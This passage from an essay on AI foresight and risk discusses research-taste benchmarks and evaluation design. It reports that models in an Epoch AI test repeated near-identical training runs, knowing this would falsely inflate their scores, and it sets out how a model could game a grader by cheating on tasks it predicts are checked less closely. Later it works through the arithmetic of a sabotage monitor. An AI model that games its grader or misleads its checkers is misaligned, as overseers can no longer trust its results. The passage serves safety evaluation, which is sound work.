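The two results are compatible because TasteVal tested the choice of experiments on well-defined problems and had another agent do the programming, while Epoch AI tested a whole research project. The Epoch AI test also used older models and only one human invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed at other inventions. Kapoor and colleagues report a similar failure in their tests of open-ended research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. These studies support the distinction Kapoor and colleagues make between verifiable and open-ended work, although they don't show that the gap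 is growing.

If AI does get better at choosing experiments, the gains could build on one another. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, the estimated chance that improvements in research taste alone would make progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment in leading laboratories improves as quickly as it did on their small tasks.

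In an economic model of AI research, progress could sustain itself for most plausible values of the key estimate if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So even rapid improvement in research taste might not lead to runaway progress if people still had to do part of the work.

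### Risks that don't depend on foresight

Some arguments about AI risk would hold even if AI never predicted the future better than people. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned about AI takeover. One of his concerns is that training rewards a model for scoring well instead of for helping people, so the model learns to game the grading.

A model can score higher by cheating even if it can predict only what its grader will detect. Suppose honest work earns an average score of 0.4, an undetected cheat earns 1, and a detected cheat earns 0. Cheating has a higher expected score than honest work if the chance of detection is below 60%, and training will then tend to reinforce it.

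If the grader catches 70% of cheats on average, cheating at random isn't worthwhile. But if it catches 90% on half the tasks and 50% on the other half, a model that can tell these tasks apart can earn an average of 0.5 by cheating on the second kind. Better prediction makes the problem worse, but the model only has to predict how closely somebody will check its current task.

In the Epoch AI test, for example, the two models misled the people checking their work while failing at the research. When they couldn't find a useful method, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would look like progress. The best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even if the method does nothing. According to Owen and Bye, transcripts show that both models recognised that repeating runs would falsely inflate their scores.

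Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training need not produce long-term goals. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. Because its training rewarded each task separately, they expect it not to write a faulty test that would lower its current score but make later high scores easy to get. This is a reason to doubt that the model would sacrifice its score on one task to gain on later ones, but it doesn't stop the model from cheating to raise its score on the current task.

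Gaming the grading may explain why AI systems would act against people's wishes, but not how they would win if people resisted. If people had already put AI systems in charge of most important work and could no longer check it, the systems might not need to outwit anyone. If people still controlled essential resources, the systems would have to overcome people's opposition, so the value of better prediction would matter.

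Misuse also doesn't require an AI that predicts events better than everyone else. Barak and Edelman expect people to use AI for warfare, surveillance and manipulation, and for those purposes an AI has to be useful to the person directing it.

By contrast, an AI would need superior foresight to secretly carry out a plan that nobody recognises as dangerous until it succeeds. It would have to anticipate the responses of many people, possibly for years, and avoid obvious corrections that might reveal what it was doing. Limits on long-range prediction are good evidence against that scenario, but much weaker evidence against the risk that Christiano describes.

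### What evaluators should measure

An evaluator who wants to know how much power prediction gives an AI should begin with a specific decision. That means listing the available actions, what each outcome is worth, what the agent would do without the new forecast and how competitors could respond. The evaluator can then give the same agent different forecasts and see how well it does. Here are invented results for two tasks:

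| | Success with the baseline forecast | Success with the AI's forecast | Success with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| Second task | 40% | 45% | 90% |

The AI's forecast adds five percentage points in both tasks. In the first, perfect prediction would add only three more points, so a developer worried about the agent should focus more on the actions it can take. In the second, better prediction could make the agent far more capable. Evaluators can't run this test for every decision, because perfect forecasts are usually available only in simulations or replays of past events.

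Evaluators could also turn Barak and Edelman's two companies into an experiment by giving two teams the same AI tools, putting a person in charge of one and an AI in charge of the other, and varying how often each team can change its plans. If the AI does best when it can act every minute, its lead may come from speed. If its lead grows when the teams must keep the same plan for months, foresight is a more likely explanation. Barak and Edelman call for research on how noise and unpredictability affect AI systems that learn by trial and error.

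TasteVal comes close to measuring decision value, because it counts the computing time that better choices save. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark instead compares models' preferences between research proposals with those of experienced safety researchers. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. A model could lose points by correctly preferring a proposal that the researchers had underrated, and only running the experiments would show that the model was right.

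General capability scores also can't replace tests of particular decisions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI capability. Better tests are also becoming more urgent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

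For rare disasters, evaluators need to create enough test cases and then adjust the results for how rare real cases are. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90% of planted sabotage attempts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. If one real action in 10,000 is sabotage, only about 0.9% of alarms will be real. But if a human review costs $100 and prevents a $100,000 loss when the alarm is real, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of sabotage is above 0.1%, so somebody should review every alarm.
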